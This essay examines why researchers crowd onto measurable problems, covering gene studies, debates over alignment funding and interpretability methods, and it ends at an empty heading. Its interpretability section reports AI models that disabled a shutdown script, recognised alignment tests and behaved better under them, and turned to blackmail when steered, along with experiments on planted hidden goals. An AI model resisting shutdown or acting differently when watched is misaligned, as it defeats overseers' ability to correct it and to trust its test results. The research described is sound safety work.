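Biologists had noticed the crowding long before economists modelled it. Aled Edwards and colleagues complained about it in a 2011 *Nature* article, "Too many roads not taken". The same team gave more detail in *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade* (Isserlin, Bader and colleagues, 2011). They counted citations for the 518 human kinases, a family of proteins that interests drug developers. Fifty of them received 84% of the citations up to 2002, when a paper charted the whole family. In 2009 the same fifty still received 74%.

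Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, found a similar pattern across the genome. The 16% of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. Some of this attention was deserved, since the most studied genes were three to five times more likely than the least studied to show certain genetic signs of importance. But they received about thirteen times as much attention.

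Besides free riding, a lack of research tools may also explain why parts of a field go unexplored. Isserlin and colleagues looked at nuclear receptors, a family of 48 proteins, many of which biologists discovered at about the same time in the 1990s. Companies tried to develop chemical tools for studying all of them and succeeded with some. By 2009, good tools were available for all of the 19 most cited receptors but only 2 of the other 29. The timing suggests that the tools attracted the research, although Isserlin and colleagues say they can't separate cause from correlation. Edwards told The Scientist that people justify making a tool by the importance of the protein, which is hard to show without the tool.

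Some genes are also harder to study for biological reasons. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* reports that neglected genes tend to have evolved more recently and to be active in fewer tissues, which makes standard methods work less well on them. A researcher who avoids such a gene may simply be responding to that difficulty.

Scientists may also misjudge the rewards of studying neglected genes. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) examined 148 studies that measured the activity of many genes at once. The experiments picked out 18,295 genes, but in their titles and abstracts the researchers mentioned only 161, most of them already well studied. Yet since 2001, papers about less-studied genes have tended to receive more citations than papers about popular ones.

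Software engineering researchers are often drawn to problems whose solutions are easy to evaluate. Prechelt (2019), in *Does ICSE Accept the Right Contributions?*, asked 26 senior researchers whether the field's leading conference was well aligned with what mattered. About three quarters were not generally happy with it. One said that "there is a lot of research under the lamppost". Another said that as reviewers came to expect more evaluation, work on software architecture became harder to do, and research moved to areas such as testing, where evaluation is easy. The interviews were informal and not a representative survey, and some respondents thought the conference was well aligned. Still, they suggest that people may prefer a problem because they can show that they solved it, whatever they believe it is worth, which is a motive the economic model leaves out.

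### What carries over to alignment

The general finding applies to alignment better than the numbers do. A visible and fairly attractive option can lead people to converge on it and the group to explore less, even if everyone chooses sensibly. But nobody can use a study of genes to estimate how much this harms alignment research, or use the model to identify which alignment topic is the medium project.

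In the model, players know exactly what the medium project is worth. A researcher who takes up machine unlearning may know how to raise the benchmark score, but not how much that would reduce the danger from advanced AI. If the field overrates a topic, researchers may gather around a low-value project. Hoelzemann and colleagues suspect that imprecise or biased information would make the streetlight effect worse, but they did not test this.

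A calculation in *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (Nakajima, 2026) shows that crowding can make a discovery less likely when people have only weak clues. One of sixteen boxes contains a prize, and eight searchers may each open one box. Each gets a clue that is right 20% of the time. If they all follow their own clues, at least one of them finds the prize 83% of the time. If they pool their clues and all open the most likely box, they succeed only 38% of the time, even though that box is a better guess than any single clue. They would do better, at 50%, by opening eight different boxes at random. A coordinator who used the pooled clues to send them to the eight most likely boxes would raise their chance to 86%.

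The 83% depends on the clues being independent. If newcomers to alignment get their hunches from the same few mentors and essays, following their own judgment will spread them out less than it seems.

People may converge on the same choices even without information about their value. Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, had 1,000 AI agents choose which of 114 economics papers to read. Agents that chose independently covered 90 papers between them, while those that could see how often earlier agents had picked each paper covered 73. Giving a paper five fictitious early picks raised its selection rate from 14% to 60%. These agents earned no payoffs, so free riding can't explain the convergence. In *Agora* (2026), AI agents shared their results while trying to improve a single metric. Most of the follow-up work went into one line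 of development, and the side branches were short and soon abandoned.

In the model, everyone also recognises a breakthrough. This assumption matters more than the one about the medium project, because exploration helps the group only if others can adopt what the explorer finds. Suppose people in the worked example recognise a high-value project with probability $r$. The first explorer gives up 2.4 in the first period, and the five players together gain $5 \times 1.8r = 9r$ on average in the second. Exploring is then worthwhile for the group only if $r$ is above about 27%. Poor recognition therefore gives the group less reason to ask people to explore, and it also reduces the explorer's own reward, so fewer people will want to.

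In alignment, $r$ could be low for the most important problems. A correct account of how to give a system the right goals might look much like several incorrect ones, and researchers can't yet test it on the systems of most concern. The field could also make the opposite error, mistaking a poor idea for a breakthrough and moving to it together. The streetlight argument is therefore incomplete if its only conclusion is that more people should search in the dark, because some of them would have to work on how to tell whether the search had succeeded.

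The model also assumes that players care only about their own earnings. In the example, a player who cared equally about everyone's earnings would explore, because a lone explorer raises the group's expected total by 6.6. Many people enter alignment research because they want the problem solved, whoever solves it, so pure free riding probably explains less of their behaviour. But they still need jobs and grants, and employers and funders often select people by visible output.

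Exploring is also more worthwhile in a longer game. With a third period, a lone explorer would expect to earn 19.2, compared with 18 for staying with the medium project throughout, so at least one player would have reason to leave it. Someone with a secure post has more time to benefit from exploring than someone with a grant for a few months, which is a reason to expect more exploration from established researchers than from beginners.

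Competition is a less reliable way to encourage exploration in alignment research than it was in the laboratory experiment. A player who left the ruby could only try mountains whose contents were hidden, and each took the same effort to check. An alignment researcher who leaves a crowded benchmark can move to another benchmark that no one is working on. Competition may therefore spread researchers over more of the measurable problems without sending anyone to the ill-posed ones.

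The remaining option is coordination, in which a funder or research leader deliberately puts some people on neglected problems. But Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, point out that the arrangements that keep scientists working on different theories can also slow their agreement on a good one. If a safety method already works against a present danger, such as people persuading a chatbot to give dangerous help, a delay in agreeing on it could do more harm than the crowding.

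## How training, funding and publication favour measurable work

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), John Wentworth argued that a field can fill up with people working on measurable problems, even if nobody especially likes those problems, because the people who work on them find it easier to stay. In the economists' model, free riding causes crowding, whereas Wentworth attributes it mainly to who gets a second grant. He claims that the large majority of people in AI safety work on easy problems instead of the ones most likely to decide whether humanity survives.

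He takes that claim as given and links to earlier essays instead of defending it in full. He says a full defence would take hundreds of pages, because he would have to answer every researcher's account of why their own work matters. Many of the replies dispute both the claim and his explanation for it.

### Alice, Bob and Carol

Wentworth tells the story of two newcomers who each spend a few months on a problem. Alice takes up eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows when its overseers can't check. Bob takes up debate, a proposal to have AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge. Alice comes to understand why ELK is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob gets small but tangible results, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him. In Wentworth's view Bob has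 made no progress on anything that matters, but funders can easily see his results and can hardly measure how much they help humanity survive.

If this selection happens across a whole field, most of the researchers who remain will be working on easy problems. Wentworth notes that the easy problems could still be the right ones. So this selection is a reason not to treat a topic's popularity as evidence of its importance, but it doesn't show that popular topics are unimportant.

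He thinks AI companies select among ideas in a similar way. In his example, the head of a lab wants to win the race to advanced AI and consults two safety thinkers. One believes alignment is too difficult to achieve while racing. The other's view, on a loose reading, sometimes permits a race. The lab adopts the second view, in a version even more permissive than the original.

Selection doesn't explain why newcomers drift towards easier problems before any funder has judged them, so Wentworth adds the example of Carol. She starts on ELK and notices that a system might tamper with the sensors its overseers rely on. In extreme cases the overseers would see no sign of trouble, so they could neither train the problem away nor learn from failed attempts. Carol wonders whether anyone could solve ELK without accurate sensors, but within seconds she sees nowhere to start and goes back to something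 easier.

Wentworth calls this "flinching" and thinks people justify it afterwards. Carol may add a simplifying assumption and call the problem impossible without it. She may say that solving an easier version will bring useful partial progress, or that her work is for near-term AI systems, which will then help with the harder problems. Most often, he thinks, she doesn't consider the gap at all, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

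The evidence for flinching is anecdotal. One commenter doubted that it happens, since alignment researchers tend to reward people who point out new difficulties. Another replied that a few years earlier people had said openly that the real problems were too hard and that they had to eat. Wentworth says participants in a workshop apparently flinched very reliably when trying to solve levels of the puzzle game Baba Is You on the first attempt, but he gives no figures. He also says a person who flinches will always find a rationalisation. That makes the idea hard to test, because a sound reason for choosing an easier problem looks the same as an excuse.

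### What happens when funders renew only visible success

The selection explanation is easier to state precisely. Suppose 50 newcomers start on a problem with a clear success criterion and 50 on a problem without one. Each gets a six-month grant, which the funder renews only if there is visible output. Assume the chance of having visible output by the end of the grant is 70% in the first group and 20% in the second.

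| Grants completed | Still funded on the measurable problem | Still funded on the unclear problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 35 | 10 |
| 2 | 24.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 17.2 | 0.4 |

After three rounds, about 17 people remain on the measurable problem and, on average, fewer than one on the unclear problem. The calculation does not include the importance of the problems. If each result on the unclear problem were worth ten times as much, the 10 results from the first round would be worth almost three times the 35 on the measurable problem, but the funder would still drop 40 of the 50 people working on the unclear one.

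Real fields keep recruiting, which narrows the gap in total numbers. If 50 people joined each side every six months, about 167 would eventually be working on the measurable problem at any time and about 63 on the unclear one. But the measurable side would have about 57 people with at least three successful grants, while the other would have an average of 0.5. Experienced people become mentors, and beginners usually take their problems from mentors, so later newcomers would probably not split evenly between the two problems.

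If each person instead received a single eighteen-month grant, with the same chances in each half-year, about 24 people on the unclear problem would have at least one result by the end, and about 49 on the measurable one. The funder would pay for 150 half-years of work on the unclear problem instead of 62, but would get proportionately more results. In this example, everyone working on the same problem has the same chance of success, so the people the funder drops were just unlucky. Real researchers differ in ability, and some problems are hopeless, so a real funder learns something from a failure.

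The evidence on how closely actual grants resemble this is mostly testimony. Ryan Kidd helps to run the mentoring programme MATS. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, a page of forum comments, he says that ideally new researchers wouldn't feel pushed into competitive grant applications so early. He would like some of them to explore for one or two years without facing the end of a six-month grant.

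One researcher who replied to Wentworth had stopped grinding out papers and was happier for it, but would have stopped sooner if short grants hadn't required visible progress. Another had left alignment, partly because funders wanted tangible results in a few narrow areas. Both were replying to an essay about this complaint, so they are not a representative sample. The best test would be to compare grant renewal rates for different kinds of problem, but funders do not appear to have published any.

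### The defence of tractability

A reply to Wentworth argued that much of what he calls streetlighting is a sensible way to choose problems by tractability, meaning the progress expected from a given amount of work. On this view, streetlighting does harm only when people don't also consider relevance.

The reply's first argument is that experts disagree about which parts of alignment are hard. Wentworth links to several differing lists of core problems. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, published 27 disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field. Most people's views of the problem must therefore be wrong, and someone who sticks to a mistaken view may spend years on an irrelevant question or a doomed approach.

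The reply suggests that this kind of persistence has done about as much damage as streetlighting. Many leading research programmes of 2018 have made little progress since. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, may once have taken about 30% of researchers' time, though the writer was unsure of the figure. Choosing decision theory may itself have been a case of streetlighting. The reply recalls that around 2012 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, believed several problems needed solving and concentrated on the one it could most easily hire for.

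The reply also points out that many "core hard problems" are not stated in a form that researchers can work on. The observation that nobody understands what goes on inside a large neural network doesn't suggest a next step in the way that machine unlearning, or even Fermat's last theorem, does. The reply therefore measures progress by methods that solve well-defined problems and would also be useful in a plan for aligning much more capable systems. Researchers should expect to change direction as they learn more about whether their work meets either condition. For example, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, moved away from interpretability because other plans looked viable and explaining enough of a model's computation looked too hard.

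The reply defends most of Carol's excuses. Adding an assumption helps a person understand a problem, and solving an easier version is a standard technique in mathematics and engineering. Near-term systems may be dangerous themselves, or may provide feedback that keeps later work on course. The reply blames incentives for Carol never thinking about the gap, but does not defend her for it. It adds that somebody must eventually solve the hard version, and that papers often exaggerate how realistic their assumptions are.

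Whether a simplification is reasonable depends on whether the method still works without it. If Carol assumes that the sensors are accurate, she has assumed away the difficulty that made ELK interesting, and her method may fail if a system tampers with them. If she assumes a small model, the method may still work on a larger one. Wentworth proposed a similar test in the comments, asking whether a piece of work would still be relevant after other people had solved the rest of the problem.

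Kidd objected to the example of Alice. He thought the theoretical objections to ELK and debate were far from ruling out workable solutions, and that people often conclude that trial and error won't work because they gave up at the first difficulty. If he is right, Alice may have been wrong to leave instead of staying as Bob did.

The disagreement is partly about whether anyone can estimate relevance well enough to use it. In the illustration, the measurable problem is 3.5 times as likely to produce a result, but the unclear problem is still the better choice if a result there would matter more than 3.5 times as much. People who disagree as widely as Yudkowsky and Christiano could easily differ by more than that in their estimates of relevance, and so rank the two problems in opposite orders. A funder who can't judge between them may choose the more tractable problem because tractability is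 easier to assess.

### Is most work in any field poor?

LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, asks users each year to review and score old posts. The reviews of *The Field of AI Alignment* differ sharply. One reviewer gave it −4, saying that Wentworth was wrong about checkable facts, including the technical background of MATS trainees, and that the essays he linked to gave his view too little support. This reviewer read most of the essay as a fan of physics-style research complaining that other people have different taste, but agreed that people at AI companies have real incentives to believe alignment is easy. Another review dismissed the essay as "armchair psychologizing".

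A more favourable reviewer gave it +4 and praised its account of recruitment and the idea of flinching, but objected to treating alignment as a single big problem that everyone should face directly. The reviewer argued that people with good research taste can do excellent work by following their curiosity, and that the field might do better to aim at a deep scientific understanding of AI.

The −4 review also cites Leo Gao, an AI researcher who had argued in the comments that most work in any field is poor, often predictably so, but that a few people do good work anyway. His example was research on making AI more capable. He thought at least 90% of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, contribute nothing to general AI, yet AI has advanced extremely fast. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and few noticed an early paper on how performance improves with scale, although both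 turned out to be very important.

Wentworth accepted that 90% of work may be poor, but complained that the *most popular* alignment work is poor, so the field copies the wrong things. Gao answered that the most popular research on AI capabilities had also been the wrong research for a long time.

Gao's comparison shows that a field can succeed despite bad incentives. This may be harder in alignment research, because a good alignment method would be harder to recognise than a language model that clearly writes better than the last one.

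Another critic of mainstream work conceded that the field would probably solve the real problems in the end by moving from one lit patch to the next, but worried that this would take far too long. A separate defence of incremental research was that nobody can tell in advance which small step will begin the chain that leads to a solution, so researchers have to take many. Time matters to both arguments, because someone who expects decades before very capable AI has less reason to object to working in lit patches than someone who expects a few years.

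### Who works on what

*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey by Arb Research, sorts papers and posts from the year to November 2025 by line of research. The totals below exclude its separate lists for AI companies.

| Area | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping or controlling models without looking inside them | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations, including attempts to make models misbehave | 183 | 24% |
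| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Systems involving several AIs or groups of people | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to align AI | 25 | 3% |
| Designs meant to be safe from the start | 13 | 2% |

These figures are consistent with the field favouring work on existing models, but they can't settle the dispute. The survey's compilers say they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning things that somebody can already write a paper about. They spent only about two hours on each line of research, and a work can appear under more than one heading. One organisation complained that its entry contained invented titles.

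The areas don't divide neatly into easy and hard problems either. Theory includes proofs about well-specified training procedures, and some interpretability work is close to ELK. Wentworth himself told Gao that the incentives in interpretability did not seem too bad. He thought interpretability might plausibly handle the core problems if it had about ten times as long as the field probably has. The survey lists nine entries on extracting latent knowledge and six on debate, although debate, Bob's topic, was the one expected to survive. Wentworth could reply that the people publishing on latent knowledge are working on Carol's easier version, but someone would have to read the papers to check.

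Estimates of staff numbers show a wider gap. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work in technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022. The active organisations in its table add up to about 122 people in interpretability, 100 in evaluations and 8 in agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what it means for a system to have beliefs and goals. About 10 others worked on agent foundations at MIRI until it stopped technical research in 2024 and turned to advocacy.

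The table puts each organisation in a single category, so all 40 people counted at Anthropic are under interpretability, for example, and any theorists at Google DeepMind are under "miscellaneous". The numbers are guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work. Even if the true number of people in agent foundations were three times the count, it would be only about 4% of the total. Whether 4% is too little depends on how promising the work is, which a headcount doesn't measure.

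### Who the trainees are

Wentworth blames recruitment for much of the problem. He says university effective altruism clubs have been the main route into alignment, and that they attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. He thinks these students lack the technical background to find a starting point on the hardest problems.

Kidd answered that this seemed quite wrong for MATS. Only about 20% of trainees in roughly the last four programmes were undergraduates, and about half of the people it accepts are working professionals. In its latest round, five other sources, including personal recommendations and posts on X, brought in more applicants than student groups did.

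The figures also don't quite fit the long reply, which described the typical trainee as a physics PhD or technical professional. Of the 90 trainees in summer 2024, twelve had a PhD in any subject and eleven were working towards one, about a quarter in total. The typical trainee was 27. Kidd's numbers correct Wentworth's picture of MATS, but they don't show where people first heard about alignment, since a 27-year-old engineer may have joined a university club at 20.

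Wentworth also thought that people who choose foundational problems are more capable, judging mainly by how smart they seemed when he spoke to them or watched them present. He suggested that Kidd check trainees' scores on standardised tests. MATS doesn't collect those, and many applicants get full marks on the coding and aptitude tests it does use, so its scores can't distinguish among the strongest. Kidd said that foundational work receives less money and interest because of worldviews and clarity of scope, and rejected the explanation that fewer people are good enough to do it. His point about scope supports part of Wentworth's case, since a funder who prefers a clear scope will favour well-defined problems however able the applicants are.

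There is little data on the outcomes of the mentoring programmes. MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes about their careers, and 72 people (46%) responded. A survey like this can show where people went afterwards, but finding out who abandoned a hard problem, and why, would require a different one. Kidd himself has warned that near-term measures of MATS's impact may be highly misleading, because nobody can directly observe a reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

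Programmes can also change their mix of topics on purpose. MATS said in a retrospective that it planned to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance" and to set up an advisory board to choose mentors. It also planned to screen more applicants for software engineering ability, which makes sense for experimental projects but may filter out people better suited to theory.

### Better recruits or different rewards

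Wentworth's main remedy is to recruit people with roughly the skills of a physicist a few years past a doctorate. He doesn't care about the degree, and his own highest is a bachelor's. He later explained that he mostly wanted people who know a lot of applied mathematics. Someone with that background may notice that part of alignment resembles something they already know and try the same tools. He doubts that training can replace years of technical study. He would also give these people their own community and venues, mostly separate from the current field, with the theory conference ILIAD as a model.

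The long reply disagrees with this diagnosis, because dozens of people with doctorates in physics or machine learning already work on alignment and, by Wentworth's account, most are presumably still under the streetlight. It proposes changing what the field rewards. Funders could pay researchers more when their results are hard for outsiders to appreciate, to make up for the publications they miss. They could also reward people whose plans at least try to cover systems far more capable than humans, and people who check whether others' work would help with such systems. Workshops could give researchers somewhere to present progress that ordinary conferences wouldn't recognise. The reply also suggests investing in making the core problems easier to study.

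In the renewal illustration, recruiting better people helps less than changing the grants. If more skilled recruits doubled the chance of a visible result on the unclear problem to 40%, about 3 of the 50 would remain after three rounds, compared with 17 on the measurable problem. If the original recruits each had one eighteen-month grant instead, about 24 would get a result, and with more skilled recruits on the same grant, about 39 would. These numbers depend on the invented chances, and the illustration leaves out Wentworth's strongest reason for wanting better recruits, which is that some people may have no chance of solving the problem.

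Both sides want new venues, but they disagree about how separate those venues should be. An organiser of ILIAD felt ambivalent about its use in this argument, called blanket dismissals of mainstream research silly, and defended several popular topics. Another commenter worried that physicists working apart from everyone else would choose whatever interested them and solve alignment much too late. A physics doctoral student who wanted to help wrote that MATS was the only route they knew, and feared they would end up doing streetlight research there.

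Some money already goes to riskier work. Kidd gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, a fellowship that mainly supports "blue sky" research. He thought this research had a low chance of success, but that some of it could be critical if alignment turns out to be very hard. He suspected that its fellows' pay was unusually low because it had little funding. But a funder who stops relying on visible output needs another way to distinguish researchers who are stuck on a hard problem from those who are unproductive, and one of the field's sharpest critics doubted that large funders can do this. Coefficient Giving, a major funder, has evaluated MATS in detail but hasn't published the results, so outsiders can't see what it looks for.

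Contests can give people working on a hard problem something to show. One past contest offered prizes for proposals on ELK. In such work, one person proposes a method and another looks for a case where it would fail, so a good counterexample can count as a result. Alice might have found one after a few months. Kidd once suggested holding more contests like this, and later noted that many contests and hackathons had appeared, but in empirical machine learning.

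## Tying a precise task to a larger goal: the example of interpretability

One way to check for progress on a hard problem is to keep the precise task, but state which larger goal it serves and why success at the task would count as progress towards that goal. Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind adopted this rule after spending much of 2024 improving scores from which they learned little.

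A language model processes text by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer of its network. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside models, can read every number, but the numbers aren't labelled. Their most ambitious aim is to reverse-engineer the whole network, as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. This aim appeals to alignment researchers because a model with concealed goals could pass every test of its behaviour, but its activations might still reveal those goals.

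### The scores researchers improved in 2024

Single neurons are often hard to interpret. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) describes one in an early image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate these concepts. It rewrites each activation as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very large dictionary. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, an introduction to this family of methods, gives "friendship", "screwdrivers" and "Paris" as examples of concepts a model might represent.

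In the basic version, the autoencoder takes an activation $x$, computes how strongly each feature is present, and rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

$$f(x) = \max(0,\; W_1x + b_1), \qquad \hat{x} = W_2 f(x) + b_2.$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W_1, W_2$ and the vectors $b_1, b_2$ to make

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

small on average. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the use of many features, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Using fewer features normally makes the reconstruction worse, so researchers plotted one against the other. A new design counted as progress if it rebuilt activations more accurately with the same number of active features.

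They also put $\hat{x}$ back into the model in place of $x$ and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. A common score, "loss recovered", compares this damage with the damage from replacing the activation with zeros, and it can make a reconstruction look much better than it is. Suppose the model's prediction loss (lower is better) is normally 2.00, rises to 2.12 with the reconstruction, and rises to 10 with zeros. The autoencoder has then recovered $(10 - 2.12)/(10 - 2.00)$, or 98.5%, of the loss. But prediction loss falls slowly as the computation used in training increases. Suppose, for illustration, that it follows the curve $1.7 + kC^{-0.15}$, where $C$ is that computation and $k$ is a constant. A model trained with about a tenth of the computation would then also have a loss of 2.12.

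Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, made this complaint about real autoencoders. He estimated that inserting one of the best available autoencoders at a single layer usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computation. Leo Gao basically agreed and said the "loss recovered" metric gave misleadingly big numbers. Neel Nanda replied that he thought researchers just didn't know how to evaluate an autoencoder's quality.

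Nanda's team at DeepMind had taken up the method as a possible way to read any activation in human terms, which would have made much of interpretability easier. As Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) admit in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, they learned little about whether it would work in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, an influential Anthropic paper on the method. Researchers applied it to the largest models without anything breaking and found designs with lower error. Zero error would have been excellent but was unrealistic, and nobody could say how much error was acceptable or what a given reduction would make possible.

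Like Minsky's comparator, the scores could rank any two autoencoders, but a higher rank was only weak evidence that an autoencoder was more useful.

### Giving the method something to do

The team learned more once it tried autoencoders on other tasks. One test involved probes, simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations to detect something. The team predicted that a probe built from a few interpretable features would generalize better to unfamiliar kinds of data than an ordinary one. This prediction was mostly wrong. Results on machine unlearning were similarly poor. Nanda and colleagues mention a partial exception, a study in which autoencoders seemed better for detecting personal information, but even there other methods did better on English-only data.

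Autoencoders did better at finding things that nobody had thought to look for. Two researchers studying why models make up facts came across features that seemed to indicate whether a model knew anything about a particular person or thing. By strengthening or suppressing these features, they could get the model to invent an answer where it would have said "I don't know", or to say "I don't know" to a simple question. The team concluded that the method was useful for this sort of discovery, but thought that researchers who already know what they are looking for do better to build a dataset for studying it. The team gave autoencoders a lower priority because the benefits did not seem to justify how much work the field was doing on them. Others have continued to work on them, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduced a new variant that June.

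The mistake is closer to the streetlight effect than to Goodhart's law, because reconstruction error measured reconstruction accurately and researchers could improve it without gaming it. They had reason to start there, since a perfect reconstruction would have been valuable. But they kept improving the score without checking whether an imperfect reconstruction was worth anything.

An interpretability method can also give a convincing answer when there is nothing to find. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions shown, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders, probes and several other methods can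 similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against explicit alternatives. Trying to use an explanation for a task guards against false findings in a different way, though a researcher who tries enough features on one task may also succeed by luck.

### North Stars and proxy tasks

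The remedy that Nanda and colleagues published in December 2025 starts with a theory of change, an account of how the work could help very capable AI turn out well. The researcher uses this to pick a North Star, an intermediate goal that would matter for safety if reached. Since the North Star usually concerns future models, the researcher also needs a proxy task that stands in for it on today's models, much like the microcosms that Hendrycks and Woodside recommended. The table gives four of the team's examples, with a way each task could mislead.

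| North Star | Proxy task | How the task could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stop models acting differently when tested | Suppress this behaviour in a current model | The intervention may change behaviour for some other reason |
| Identify hidden goals in powerful future systems | Plant a goal in a model and ask people who don't know it to find it | A planted goal may be easier to find than one that arose by itself |
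| Detect deception in future systems | Detect lies in natural settings, such as a model denying that it faked a test | The examples may not really be deception |
| Control what a model learns when developers can't remove a misleading cue from its data | Put a cue in every training example and stop the model learning it without changing the data | A cue that researchers chose may be simpler than real ones |

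Nanda and colleagues suggest testing a proxy task by imagining that the work has succeeded. If success would not make the researcher more confident of progress towards the North Star, the task is a poor proxy. The answer depends on how much more likely success would be if the progress were real than if it were not. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a new method is a real advance. If a real advance would pass the task 90% of the time and a useless method 80% of the time, a pass raises the researcher's confidence only to 22%. If the figures are 60% and 10%, a pass raises it to 60%. The second task is harder to pass, but passing it is much stronger evidence. Lower reconstruction error was like the first task, since a new autoencoder could easily achieve it without being any more useful.

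The team also recommends trying the simplest method first. While solving maths problems in a computer terminal, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. Nanda's team began by reading the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, so they never needed to examine its activations. The explanation may not hold for every model, since the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown despite the clearer instruction.

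A project can begin without a proxy task, provided the researcher starts in a promising setting and sets a time limit. The team aims for two weeks, after which the researcher looks for an objective task that would confirm the findings. If there is none, the researcher should usually stop, or extend the time once at most. In one such project, two researchers compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The models differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The researchers guessed that the base model could already do this but didn't do it at the right moments. So they built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only signalled when to go back, and this recovered much of the reasoning model's performance. They devised this task after having the idea,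 but the hybrid could still have failed.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, whose team Nanda and colleagues admire, finds objective tasks helpful as a final check but not during the research. One of his projects began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and had no definite goal for a month or two, before the discovery of an internal direction that seemed to correspond to the model's usual persona. Nanda and colleagues think this works for Lindsey's team because it has unusually good research taste and early access to new models, and they do not expect most readers to have either.

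### A model that recognised its tests

Lindsey's team also did the work that Nanda and colleagues use as their main example. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model, and the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one, it chose the most ethical action. The score was therefore weak evidence of how the model would act when it did not think it was being tested.

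To investigate, the team used a steering vector. Researchers give a model two prompts that differ in the concept of interest, here whether the situation is a test, and subtract one set of activations from the other. The difference $v$ is a rough direction for that concept. While the model runs, they replace an activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. This partly suppressed the recognition, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, although researchers had hoped they would find cleaner directions for concepts of this kind.

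The result shows that the 0% was misleading, but 8% is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. Nanda and colleagues consider current alignment tests highly contrived. The vector might also have included something related to misalignment, so subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. They doubt this happened but say researchers need to check for it. One check would be to subtract vectors for unrelated concepts and see whether misbehaviour rises by as much.

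The choice of vector also matters. Several vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test, but didn't make it resort to blackmail in a test scenario, whereas the successful vector did. A researcher who had only tried to reduce those mentions could have chosen any of them and reported success. But choosing the vector that produced the most blackmail would have been worse, because the team wanted to find out how much the model would misbehave. The project began when Lindsey wondered what would happen if he steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, so the proxy task describes the work in hindsight better than it describes how the team arrived at it.

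Even so, the example passes the test of a good proxy fairly well. The North Star concerns models that do not exist yet, and Sonnet 4.5 was one of the closest available substitutes. Researchers had predicted this behaviour for years, but according to Nanda and colleagues, hardly any model showed it before 2025, so there was little to test methods on.

### A hidden goal as a test of understanding

Some interpretability researchers worry that proxy tasks reward useful tricks over understanding. Nanda and colleagues respond by citing an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to have a hidden goal and then asked other researchers to discover it. The task has a definite answer because the experimenters trained the goal into the model. The task is also to find out what interpretability researchers most want to know about a real model.

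The experiment had a flaw that shows how a good task can reward the wrong skill. The investigators could search a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were the suspicious ones used to plant the goal, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. Nobody expects a goal that arises by accident to come with such documents, and Nanda and colleagues doubt these solutions would find one. They still think the experiment taught researchers something about finding hidden goals.

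A later method does better on this point. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They gave this tool to AI agents and tested them on a benchmark that involved investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents outperformed the alternatives and could succeed even without access to the misaligned model's training data.

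Much like sparse autoencoders, the method is trained for reconstruction. This time, the researchers also tested whether the results helped someone find a problem. They used the tool in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model represented the situation as a test without saying so. An investigator who counted only the suspicions the model stated, as in the Sonnet 4.5 example, would have missed these cases.

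### Objections to proxy tasks

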